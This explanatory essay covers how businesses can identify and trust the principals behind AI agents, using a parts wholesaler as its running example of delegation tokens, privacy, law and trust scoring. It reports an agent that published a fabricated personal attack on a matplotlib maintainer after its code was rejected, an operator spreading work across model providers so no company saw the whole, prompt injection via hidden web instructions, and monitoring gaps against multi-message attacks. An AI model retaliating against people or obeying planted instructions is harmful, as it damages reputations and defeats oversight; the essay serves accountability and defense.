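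Kurtz and Krawiecka argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. If they are right, asking a customer to name the person responsible for its agent is a useful test. A customer that takes two weeks to answer is unlikely to notice quickly when its agent goes wrong. The named employee doesn't become the principal, though, and the bus company still owes the money if that employee leaves.

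### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun operated on the open internet without any of these checks. The agent, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, published a personal attack on a matplotlib maintainer who had rejected its code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) is the maintainer's own account.

Shambaugh is a volunteer on the project, whose software has about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh therefore closed the agent's request. The agent looked into Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the internet for personal information and published a post of about 1,100 words. In the post, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity and presented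 invented details as fact.

Shambaugh wrote on 12 February that it was impossible to find out whose computer the agent was running on. Anyone could install OpenClaw, the program behind it, without registering. No AI company ran the agent, so none could simply shut it down. Public records of its activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, showed that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was at work, but it did not identify the owner. Shambaugh asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they wished, and asked anyone who claimed the agent to send a unique key and then post the same key on one of its accounts. Like a domain check, this would have proved control without revealing a name.

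The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh reports that the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had given the agent its own accounts, kept it away from personal data and switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it was doing. The operator supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words, and when it reported comments on its work, usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

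Nobody has verified this story. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it and there was no agent. These estimates come from the person attacked, but Shambaugh gives evidence for and against each possibility, including the operator's interest in playing down their part.

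Shambaugh's account also differs from that of Nguyen and colleagues, who describe the agent's identity as one that passed for human. Shambaugh had recognised it as an AI agent before the attack appeared, and the programmer Willison (2026) thought its code request "clearly AI generated", but knowing that it was an agent did not reveal who had sent it.

If the operator told the truth, the four questions identify the operator as the principal, but not by name. The operator gave the agent its goal, which was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and could have stopped it at any time. Nobody had agreed to answer for it. Asking who benefited would have been misleading, because someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading online. Shambaugh thinks opportunists with no connection to the agent probably created it.

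### The privacy objection

Shambaugh argues that reputation depends on being able to trace actions to individuals, and has called for rules that make agents' owners traceable. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Flanagan, who works on digital identity standards, warns of a drawback to such rules: identifying agents can expose the people who use them. Someone may use an agent because of a disability, to manage an illness, or to look for new work without telling existing clients.

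Websites already track their visitors, but an agent's requests may reveal more than a browsing history. Flanagan contrasts a person who visits several airline websites with one who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer knowing. No single company needs all of that information, but companies could combine what each had learned if every agent carried an identifier that led back to its user.

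*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that combines information from sources anyone can query online into a dossier on a person. On intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and locations, AI agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers rated the dossiers on themselves highly accurate, and their median estimate of the human work each represented was 30 hours. In one case the agent worked out a home address from a family's email domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name.

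The objection is strongest for individuals. The bus company appears in a public register and wants the wholesaler to know where to deliver. It may want to hide its purchases from competitors, but a confidentiality clause can deal with that. A named employee has more at stake, and a person who sends an agent to a pharmacy or a housing charity has even more.

One option is to give each user a pseudonym that an authority can trace to a person under legal process. A personhood credential doesn't allow this, since Adler and colleagues designed it so that even the issuer cannot trace its use. The Chinese scheme in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* does, because two institutions each hold half of the link between pseudonym and person, and together they can identify the person. If GitHub had required something similar, a court could have identified MJ Rathbun's operator while other users still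 saw only a pseudonym.

Openable pseudonyms protect people only as well as the institutions that hold the links. A government that controls both halves could unmask a critic as easily as a fraudster, so the scheme needs independent courts and a record of every request. Each service should also see a different pseudonym, or companies could still combine what they know. Paleka and colleagues' results suggest that an investigator with an AI agent may be able to identify someone from traces such as writing, timing and web domains, without asking a court. The evidence is indirect, because their experiment built dossiers on volunteers and did not try to unmask pseudonyms. Still, Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator, and chose not to publish them.

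The other reply is to scale checks to the stakes. Flanagan points out that a service may need quite different information for different purposes and sometimes needn't identify the agent at all. It can also verify that an agent has authority to do something without learning who granted it. A wholesaler could sell €200 of wiper blades to anyone who pays in advance, require a verified business identity for €2,200 of brake pads on credit, and ring a named employee before releasing a €20,000 gearbox on credit (illustrative figures). This spares most small customers an intrusive check and saves the wholesaler money.

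Scaling checks to the value of the transaction works well for the wholesaler, whose possible loss is roughly the value of the order, but badly where the harm falls outside the transaction. The agent MJ Rathbun offered a free, minor improvement to some code, which would have justified almost no checks, but it damaged a person's reputation on another website. A project like matplotlib cannot tell from the size of a contribution which agent will cause trouble. It would do better to ask every agent for an openable pseudonym, since an honest contributor would lose little privacy if the institutions behind it are sound. Such pseudonyms are not yet widely available, so the project's main alternatives are to demand real names or keep unsupervised agents out.

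## Recording whom an agent acts for and what it may do

The wholesaler may know who the bus company is but not whether the company sent Tuesday night's order for 40 sets of brake pads. It needs a record that links the order to the company, the agent and the limits the company set. How the agent signs in determines whether the wholesaler gets that record.

### Logging in as the customer

Security engineers call it "impersonation" when an agent signs in with the workshop manager's password or works in a browser where the manager has already signed in. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, South (2025) warns that nobody can later tell the user's actions from the agent's. The agent also gets all of the manager's access, so it could change the delivery address when its only job was to buy pads. To shut it out, the manager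 has to change the password.

The alternative is delegation. The agent signs in as itself and presents a token, which is a signed digital record of what someone has allowed it to do. Most such schemes build on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without handing over their password. In the "on behalf of" pattern that South recommends, an order would go through these steps:

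1. The agent proves its own identity to an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens.
2. The manager signs in to the same server and approves particular permissions, such as ordering brake parts.
3. The server gives the agent a signed token with two identities in it. The user goes in a field called "sub", for subject, and the agent in one called "act", for actor, or "azp", for authorised party.
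4. The agent sends the token with its order, and the wholesaler checks it before accepting.

The idea of recording both the agent's name and the user's is much older than AI agents. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber, 1992) gives a logic for it. In the paper, one party "speaks for" another if a service may treat the first party's statements as the second's own. The paper uses a different expression, which keeps both names, for a computer working on a user's behalf, so that a service can set permissions for the pair and not just for the user.

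OAuth's designers had individual users in mind, so the "sub" field will usually contain the workshop manager's identifier and not the bus company's, even though the company is the actual principal. South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent that several people share, a likely arrangement in a workshop with two shifts.

### Checking one order

Suppose the bus company runs its own authorisation server, which issued a token for its purchasing agent (the contents are illustrative).

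| Item | In the token | What the wholesaler checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The bus company's authorisation server | The signature matches the key the company supplied when it opened its account |
| Principal | The workshop manager, for the bus company | The company has confirmed that this manager may buy parts |
| Agent | purchasing-agent-7 | The sender can prove that it holds this agent's private key |
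| Scope | Order brake parts | The order contains nothing else |
| Spending cap | €3,000 a week | €2,200 fits within what remains for this week |
| Expiry | Midnight on Sunday | The order arrived before then |
| Revocation | The address of the issuer's list of cancelled tokens | This token is not on the list |

The issuer comes first because every other line depends on it. If the purchasing-service firm had issued the token, it would be vouching for its own mandate as operator, and the wholesaler would need the bus company to confirm at least once that it had hired the firm.

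The agent's private key matters because many tokens work for anyone who copies them. For bank transfers and other risky transactions, South points to FAPI, a stricter version of OAuth that ties each token to its sender.

A wholesaler cannot check the weekly spending cap alone, because it sees only its own sales. If the agent bought €1,500 of pads from a competitor on Monday, Tuesday's order brings the week's total to €3,700, but each wholesaler sees a valid token and an order below the cap. Only a party that sees all the purchases, such as the issuer or the bus company's bank, can enforce a weekly limit.

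Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, uses signed records of particular decisions instead. The customer signs an "Intent Mandate" when giving the instruction and a "Cart Mandate" when approving a specific basket. The customer can also authorise a purchase in advance, in which case the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, but only if the basket meets the stated conditions exactly. This suits a workshop that restocks at night, but the Cart Mandate then depends on the agent's judgement that the basket qualifies.

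Cancelling a token early is difficult too. A wholesaler that checks only the signature and expiry date will keep accepting a token after the bus company has withdrawn it. Short expiry times help, but less so when agents work fast. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports Parakhin's analysis of how much damage an agent can do between the cancellation and the expiry. If an agent performs *v* operations a minute and its token has *T* minutes left, it can perform up to *v* × *T* operations after the cancellation. If the token allows only *n* operations, the limit is *n*, however fast the agent works. Parakhin found that limiting the number of operations cut unauthorised ones by a factor of 120. The difference is trivial for an agent that orders twice a week, but an agent stuck in a loop could place 60 orders in an hour, and a five-order token would stop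 it after five.

### Ownership and delegation as separate records

The token in the table expires on Sunday, but the wholesaler may have to find out in March who was responsible for the order. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* uses two records to deal with this. An ownership record pairs an agent with the human responsible for it and has no end date. A delegation record lists the human, the agent, a permission, a start time and an end time. In the paper's example, Alice owns a trading agent and lets it make trades of up to $50,000 between two dates. After the second date, the agent may no longer trade, but Alice still owns it.

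The paper defines authorisation by combining the records. User *u* has authorised agent *a* to perform action *p* at time *t* if and only if

An agent may use a permission on a user's behalf at a given time if the user owns the agent, the user has delegated that permission to it for a period that includes that time, and the delegation has not been revoked.

A program on a blockchain controls the agent's wallet and releases a transaction only if the user owns the agent, has delegated that action to it for a period that includes the present, and has not revoked the delegation. The relevant time is when the blockchain confirms the transaction, not when someone sends it. Alice could therefore send a cancellation before her agent sends a trade and still see the trade go through, because the blockchain confirmed the trade first.

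The definition requires the same *u* in both records, which suits someone who owns the agent they use but not the bus company, which hires its agent. The purchasing-service firm owns the agent, but the brake-pad budget is the bus company's to delegate. The wholesaler can drop this requirement and keep the useful part of the idea. One record would then name the firm that runs the agent, and the other would name the company whose money the agent may spend. If the bus company changes supplier, only the delegation ends, and the wholesaler can still see who ran the agent last month.

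The example also sets no limit on total spending. Its $50,000 limit applies to each trade, so ten trades of $50,000 would all satisfy the definition.

### Why authority must shrink at each handover

A purchasing agent may pass parts of its job to other agents, such as one that compares prices and another that places the order. Each needs some authority, but no agent should be able to pass on more than it has. South calls narrowing permissions at each step "scope attenuation". The agent that compares prices needs to read price lists but not to buy anything. If it inherited the purchasing agent's token, an attacker who hijacked it with a doctored web page could spend the bus company's €3,000.

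South describes two ways to restrict what a token permits. Under OAuth's token exchange standard, the purchasing agent asks the authorisation server for a more limited token to give to its helper. The server keeps control and can cancel tokens easily, but each handover takes time. With token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits, whoever holds a token can add restrictions to it without contacting the issuer. This is faster and works between organisations that share no server, but a customer who cancels the original token has no sure way to cancel the copies further down the chain.

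A budget also needs a limit on combined spending. If the purchasing agent gives three ordering agents a cap of €3,000 each, none of them has more authority than it does, but together they could spend €9,000. Their caps must add up to no more than the purchasing agent's own cap, or all their spending must count toward one running total with that cap.

Tallam, who works for the software company Kamiwaza AI, found that authority had grown by accident, without any attack, on a business platform in everyday use. The platform was supposed to confine each user's session to one workspace. When it failed to link a session to its workspace, it fell back on a general login, and the user's later requests reached material outside the workspace. Engineers fixed this by making the request fail whenever the link failed. In another case, the platform reported that a user had entered a workspace successfully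 when the step that set the limits had failed. These are a few bugs on one platform, reported by an insider, so they don't show how common such faults are. They do suggest that an auditor could test an agent by breaking the step that narrows its authority and checking whether it keeps working.

Limits on an agent's access can mislead people even when they work properly. Tallam gives the example of an analyst who asks for a summary of a company's liabilities. The agent that collects the documents rightly has no access to a restricted memo about one of them, so the analyst gets a summary that looks complete but leaves out the memo. Similarly, an agent that couldn't open one supplier's price list should say so when it reports the cheapest brake pads.

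### The confused deputy

Narrow tokens also help with a problem that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so it had permission to write there. The directory also held the billing file. A user told the compiler to save output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and the system did not record whose authority the compiler was using for each task.

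The purchasing-service firm could become a confused deputy if it ordered for all 50 of its clients through one account with the wholesaler. A message from the haulage firm might lead the agent to charge gearboxes to the bus company, and the wholesaler would see an order from an account entitled to charge either client. If each order must include a token from the client paying for it, the agent cannot use the haulage firm's token to charge the bus company. The wholesaler has to require these tokens, because the service firm may find one account more convenient.

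Separate tokens don't help when an attacker gets the agent to act against the client it is working for. Instructions hidden in a supplier's web page could cause the bus company's agent to buy overpriced pads with the company's own token. An order within the scope and the cap will pass every check in the table.

### What a valid token doesn't prove

An order under the cap can also pass every check when the agent has misread a stock figure. So can an order from a principal who does not intend to pay, like the haulage firm with its gearboxes. The token proves only that the principal authorised the agent to place the order, so the wholesaler has to judge the agent's competence and the principal's honesty from other evidence.

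The token is still useful because it limits how much the bus company can lose in a week through its agent's mistakes. It also gives the wholesaler a signed record to produce if the haulage firm later denies having ordered the gearboxes.

A token is weaker evidence that anyone thought about the order. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. The agent may turn this into hundreds of actions within seconds, and an analyst who had to approve each one would soon click "yes" without reading. One of South's remedies is to have people approve a plain-language instruction, which software then translates into precise permissions. This means fewer approvals, but a mistake in the translation would end up in a correctly signed token. If "keep four weeks of pads in stock" became permission to buy any brake part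 in any quantity, the wholesaler couldn't tell that the manager had meant something narrower.

### Recording people and algorithms in securities trading

Since 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/590 has required investment firms in the EU to identify clients and algorithms separately when they report securities transactions to a regulator. Each report identifies the buyer and the seller. Separate fields identify the person or algorithm responsible for carrying out the trade and, if the firm made the investment decision, the person or algorithm within the firm that made it. The firm gives each algorithm a code, which it must use consistently and must not reuse for another algorithm.

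A regulator can therefore identify a pension fund as the client and separately identify the algorithm that executed its order. The wholesaler could copy this layout in its order log. But the reports arrive after the trade, so they help with investigations and don't prevent an unauthorised purchase. Each firm also makes up its own codes for algorithms, so nobody can tell from the codes alone that two firms use the same software. To spot a fault shared by ten customers, the wholesaler would also need a code from the software's developer.

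### Standards and practice in late 2026

Agents that buy from other companies have no equally settled system. South concluded in October 2025 that existing methods worked well when one organisation controlled both the agent and the services it used, but poorly when the agent used another organisation's services, as these agents do.

Engineers were still working on the problem a year later, when Flanagan attended the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The working groups responsible for OAuth and for the identity of running software both discussed agents there, and an exploratory session covered tracing what agents do and for whom. The working groups debated whether an identifier in OAuth refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. This matters to the wholesaler because blocking an identifier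 shared by every copy of a product would shut out all the customers who use it. Flanagan expects that deciding when to use the various mechanisms, and what information to send, will be at least as hard as building them.

Web Bot Auth, another proposal before the IETF, would let agents sign their requests to websites. South calls it promising and notes that several large web infrastructure companies support it. The signature would identify the platform that runs the agent, so the wholesaler would learn that the agent came from the purchasing-service firm but not which client it was acting for.

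*When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that the security company Arkose Labs found no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented in 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate. Arkose sells protection against bots, so it benefits from alarming numbers. It also counted only verified disclosures, so the 97.7% may include agents that identified themselves without proof. Even if the true figure were much lower, a wholesaler that refused every undeclared agent would turn away a lot of genuine customers.

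Companies often can't identify agents on their own systems either. Stojan cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity and 68% could not reliably tell agents from people in their logs. These numbers are rough, because the note draws on surveys that security vendors sponsored and its publisher describes it as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. But they fit with the surveys in which most organisations ran agents on shared keys or staff credentials.

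### Whether the customer's permission is enough

Websites can block agents that identify themselves, which gives agents a reason not to do so. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a dispute of this kind. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that it did not allow this. Browsers normally send websites a short description of themselves. Perplexity chose not to use a description that would have revealed the assistant and let Amazon block it.

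Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the law punishes a person who enters a computer, and that the person entering Amazon's computers was the user, who used the assistant as a tool. The assistant sent pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers and received instructions on where to click, but on the evidence before the court those servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judge also worried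 that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a customer's permission is enough without the platform's. The law firm ZwillGen points out in its *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) that the court decided who had accessed Amazon's site, not whether Perplexity was authorised to. An earlier Ninth Circuit case suggests that users' permission may not be enough when the company itself accesses the platform. In 2016 the court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Power's users had agreed to the messages. Judge Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had assumed without discussion that Power had accessed Facebook's computers.

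The opinion also leaves open claims by Amazon under other parts of the law, and a different result on new facts about Perplexity's control of the assistant. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court turned down Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon has since filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeals court. Constantin (2026) reported the complaint on 21 September in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, which also covered Amazon's decision to block Muse, an AI product from Meta.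 New evidence about Perplexity's servers could matter a good deal, because the August ruling depended on what they did.

The wholesaler can already state in its terms that customers may order through agents as long as each agent declares itself and carries a token from the customer. A customer whose agent logs in with the manager's password would then be breaking a contract, whatever the courts decide about hacking.

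## Assessing the principal and the agent on separate evidence

Beyond a valid token, the wholesaler needs one set of evidence about the bus company and another about its agent.

| Party | Evidence | Where the wholesaler can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Strength of identification | A company register, a signed business credential, a call to a number already on file |
| Principal | Past instructions and disputes | Orders the firm disowned, discounts it claimed wrongly |
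| Principal | Quality of supervision | How quickly a named person answers a query about an order |
| Principal | Ability to pay | Past invoices, published accounts, a credit report |
| Agent | Tested competence | Results of trial orders with known answers |
| Agent | Resistance to planted instructions | Results of tests with instructions hidden in web pages |
| Agent | Respect for limits | Attempts to buy outside the permitted scope or above the cap |
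| Agent | Stability across versions | Results of the same tests before and after each update |

Identification comes first because the rest of a firm's record, such as ten years of prompt payment, is no reason to trust an order from someone else using the firm's name.

The wholesaler rarely sees a principal's instructions, but it sees the disputes that follow. Someone has to read each dispute before it counts against the principal or the agent. Returned parts usually point to a fault in the agent, but if a firm accepts a delivery and then denies placing the order, the dispute counts against the firm.

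Supervision is harder to observe from outside. Each time an agent runs, the software in *KYA* records how much human oversight the agent's settings require and how much people actually exercised. If the settings require approval for some actions but the agent runs alone 90% of the time, the software flags the gap. Although this evidence comes from the agent's log, it is about the firm's management. A wholesaler that can't see such logs can put an unusual order on hold and measure how long a reply takes.

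Ability to pay can change quickly. The haulage firm may have paid every invoice until the month it ran out of money, so a recent credit report can outweigh years of good conduct.

Testing an agent's competence does not require knowing whom it works for. The operator or an independent tester can, for example, give it 200 orders with known answers and count the errors. The agent's own confidence is no substitute for such a test. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a mathematical policy for deciding how much weight an organisation should give to an AI system's recommendations. The policy treats the system's stated confidence and past reliability as separate quantities, and makes trust depend mainly on evidence from outside the system.

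It is hard to tell from a clean log whether an agent resists planted instructions, because it may have obeyed some that nobody noticed. *KYA* reports testing its own monitoring software on 1,200 attacks from two public test kits. The software blocked or flagged 1,068 of them (89%), but a flag only logs the problem and lets the action go ahead. Most of the attacks it missed spread their instructions over several messages. The paper adds that the miss rate in practice is probably higher, because the test kits contain mainly published attacks.

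Refused attempts to exceed a limit are worth recording even though they cause no loss. If an agent tries three times to buy an engine with a token for brake parts, the token prevents the purchase, but the attempts suggest that the agent would have bought it if allowed.

### How an update affects each record

An agent's record describes a particular combination of model, standing instructions and tools. If the operator replaces the model on Monday, Tuesday's order comes from an agent with the same name that may read stock figures differently. New standing instructions can make as much difference. Five hundred correct orders from the old version are evidence about the new one only as far as the two behave alike, which nobody knows without testing.

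The bus company's record still applies after the update, because the same people give the instructions, manage the agent and pay the invoices. A change of owners would make that record weaker evidence, but it wouldn't affect the evidence of the agent's competence. The way the company handles an update can also add to its record, since letting one go live without testing it is bad supervision.

*KYA* detects changes to an agent by computing a fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever any of 18 of the agent's settings does. These settings include the model, the standing instructions, the tools and the level of human oversight. A new fingerprint triggers a review, with a list of what changed. The reviewer needs the list because the fingerprint alone doesn't show whether someone replaced the model or only corrected a spelling mistake in the agent's description.

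The fingerprint misses changes outside those settings, such as a provider altering a model without renaming it or a parts database returning different data. The operator can catch some of these changes by repeating a fixed set of test orders every week, even when the fingerprint has not changed.

### The Know Your Principal scheme

*KYA* (May 2026) turns this kind of evidence into a score from 0 to 100 with its Know Your Principal scheme. The scheme uses "principal" in the computer-security sense, which includes agents. Every participant starts at 50 and loses points for misconduct.

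| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Calling a tool outside the agent's approved list | 3 |
| Requesting a tool that the user's role does not allow | 2 |
| Attempting an action that a policy blocks | 2 |
| Leaking data | 10 |
| Crossing the boundary between one customer's data and another's | 15 |

A score of 75 or more counts as "trusted", 40 to 74 as "neutral", 15 to 39 as "risky" and anything lower as "blocked". Ignoring recovery, four out-of-scope calls take a newcomer from 50 to 38, which is risky, and twelve take it to 14, which is blocked. A single attempt to cross a customer boundary takes a newcomer from 50 to 35. An organisation that uses the software can increase the deductions but cannot set them below the defaults.

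The default weights come from expert judgement, the governance literature and tests with simulated attacks. According to the paper, nobody has calibrated them against real incidents. A difference of a few points between two agents therefore means little, even if it puts them in different bands.

The paper also leaves unclear how anyone becomes trusted. It lists only deductions, so good conduct earns nothing directly. Scores recover over time, but the paper gives no rate or ceiling. If recovery stops at 50, no participant can reach the trusted band from the starting score. If it continues to 100, an agent that does nothing for long enough becomes trusted. A wholesaler would want 500 correct orders to raise an agent's score more than 500 idle days do.

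The released software doesn't fill this gap. Veldt Labs' *veldt-kya* documents three more deductions: 7 points for a policy violation, 5 for a statement that the agent's sources do not support, and 1 for receiving an attack, even if the agent refused to comply. It describes no event that raises a score. In one of Veldt Labs' examples, a privileged action requires a score of at least 45. Six attacks in quick succession would take a new agent to 44, so a competitor could lock an agent out of that action even though it had done nothing wrong.

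*KYA* also gives agents a separate risk score, in which a higher number is worse and each repeat of the same misconduct adds less than the one before. Each kind of misconduct adds its weight multiplied by log₂(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of times it happened in a set period, normally 24 hours. Twelve out-of-scope calls therefore add 3.7 times as much as one, whereas Know Your Principal deducts twelve times as much. The logarithm suits an agent stuck in a loop, which may repeat a single mistake many times in a minute.

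### Adding the firm to the scheme

Suppose the wholesaler applies these deductions to the bus company and its agent (the events are illustrative). The agent leaks a confidential price list once and makes two out-of-scope calls:

50 − 10 − 3 − 3 = 34

The company asks for delivery to an address that isn't on its account, and a policy blocks the request:

50 − 2 = 48

The agent is now risky and the company is neutral. The average of their scores, 41, would fall in the neutral band and hide the agent's problem.

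However, the published scheme could not produce the company's score. It keeps separate rows for users, agents and service accounts, which are automated jobs such as a nightly stock update. An organisation has no score of its own and appears only as a label on the rows that belong to it. Adding a fourth kind of row requires a new release of the software.

This design is reasonable because *KYA* is for organisations that govern their own staff and software, and these organisations don't need to score themselves. The wholesaler is on the other side of the transaction and does need to assess the company. It could use the workshop manager's row as a stand-in, but the company would lose that record when the manager left, and a firm with ten managers would have ten separate records and no combined one.

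Scoring a firm therefore means adding a separate list of events to the scheme, because none of the five deductions covers an unpaid invoice or a disowned order. The wholesaler might deduct 10 points for an unpaid invoice and 15 for a disowned order, and add a point for each month in which the firm pays on time (illustrative figures). It would also have to decide whose score to lower when the cause of a failure is in doubt.

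### Vetting the people who use a model

AI developers already vary what they allow according to who is asking. Finding a flaw in a computer system takes the same skills whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. A developer that looks only at the request must either turn away honest security staff or risk helping criminals. OpenAI therefore launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, which lets vetted users do security work that its models restrict on ordinary accounts. The model is the same, but OpenAI allows these users to do more with it because it has evidence about them.

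An earlier OpenAI check verified organisations but not their individual users, as the analyst Litan observed in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), so a dishonest employee of a verified firm could have passed unnoticed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the newer programme also covers individuals, who verify their own identity, while enterprises apply for their teams. Members can reach higher tiers by giving further proof that they are legitimate defenders.

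Individuals must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, the kind that banks run on new clients. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to turn on extra account security and sign in with a passkey stored on a hardware device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who do not comply return to standard access. The passkey makes it harder for a criminal to steal a vetted account and benefit from someone else's identity check.

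OpenAI asks organisations to identify themselves and a main contact, describe their relationship with OpenAI and explain how they plan to use the access. They must accept participation terms and be ready to answer further questions before and after OpenAI grants access.

The programme is now called Daybreak Access (OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*). OpenAI introduced its two tiers, Blue and Red, in August (TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). A more restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that it would go first to a few approved customers. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a software directory entry, adds that even Red-tier organisations need separate approval for it. Red-tier organisations must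 use multi-factor authentication and single sign-on, which links each session to an employee's work account.

Like other identity checks, these reveal little about a user's honesty, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that they will not prevent all misuse. The duty to answer questions after admission helps, because it lets OpenAI revise its judgement in light of later conduct.

Vetting can also exclude people for reasons that have nothing to do with their trustworthiness. A freelance researcher may have no employer to apply on their behalf, and a small charity may not have single sign-on. Others can't afford the service. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* that OpenAI responded to the cost problem in September with $1 billion in credits for people who defend computer systems.

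Governments can add their own grounds for excluding users. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners approved by the Trump administration, and said such a process should not become the long-term default. Earlier that month Anthropic had taken two new models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Nationality is easy to check but is poor evidence of what a person will do. The security expert Alex Stamos said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

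Refused applicants need a way to challenge the decision. OpenAI lists things to check before contacting support, such as whether the user is in the approved workspace, which helps fix technical mistakes. A proper appeal also requires the reason for the refusal and a review by someone who did not make the original decision. Appeals are needed more here than in the parts trade, because a garage refused by one wholesaler can buy its brake pads elsewhere, while only a few companies offer the strongest models.

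### Judging agents by what they do

The wholesaler cannot control its customers' agents and can only watch how they behave. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, tried to judge agents from the same position. They built Cairn, a service through which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have dealt with, and tested its rating method on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

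The researchers had a language model score three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters, which produced 14,966 ratings. The model used a written rubric from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). About 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65 and about 10% averaged below 0.35. The weak commenters mostly stayed on topic and seemed to act in good faith, but they reasoned badly, made little effort or promoted themselves. The model also detected 18 attempts to plant instructions in comments.

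Agents' quality scores were almost uncorrelated with their popularity on Moltbook. On a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.03 for upvotes and 0.02 for karma, the site's running total of approval. The median karma was 117 in the low-scoring group and 116 in the high-scoring group.

A second model rescored 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed with the first (correlation 0.85), differing most on comments of middling quality. The scores are therefore fairly consistent, but two language models may make the same mistakes, and the main comparison did not test the scores against human judgement or later conduct. Writing a sensible comment is also a different skill from ordering the right brake pads. The wholesaler can conclude from the study that an agent's popularity is a poor substitute for checking its work, and that an outsider can do such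 checks cheaply.

Three comments are also a small sample. Cairn allows for this by starting each agent's published score at 0.5 and moving it only as evidence accumulates. A rating based only on inspecting an agent counts half as much as one based on using it directly. Three half-weight ratings, such as those in the Moltbook study, can move a score by at most 0.07. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, which is very fast for a wholesaler whose customers order twice a week. A half-life of several months would probably suit the wholesaler better.

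Chard and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew how reliable each agent was. The scores of faulty agents came within 0.017 of their true accuracy on average. But when dishonest raters gave every other agent the lowest score, the system worked only while most raters were honest. The wholesaler's own records don't have this weakness, although they cover fewer orders.

### A first estimate for a new agent

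When the bus company sends a new agent, the wholesaler has no past orders to judge it by. Know Your Principal gives a newcomer a score of 50, the same as an old agent that misbehaved and then recovered to 50. Cairn also starts newcomers in the middle of its scale, but it reports zero confidence alongside the score so that a reader can tell an unknown agent from an average one. EigenTrust, a method for computing trust across a network, treats newcomers as untrusted. Karma3 Labs' *Local Trust* notes that this helps against Sybil attacks, but it makes honest newcomers start at the bottom.

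None of these starting values depends on what the wholesaler knows about the bus company. Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, have proposed ways to use such knowledge. In ReGreT, which Sabater and Sierra published in 2001, an agent with little experience of another can use its experience of the other's group. A good experience with one member of a firm therefore raises the agent's expectations of that member's colleagues.

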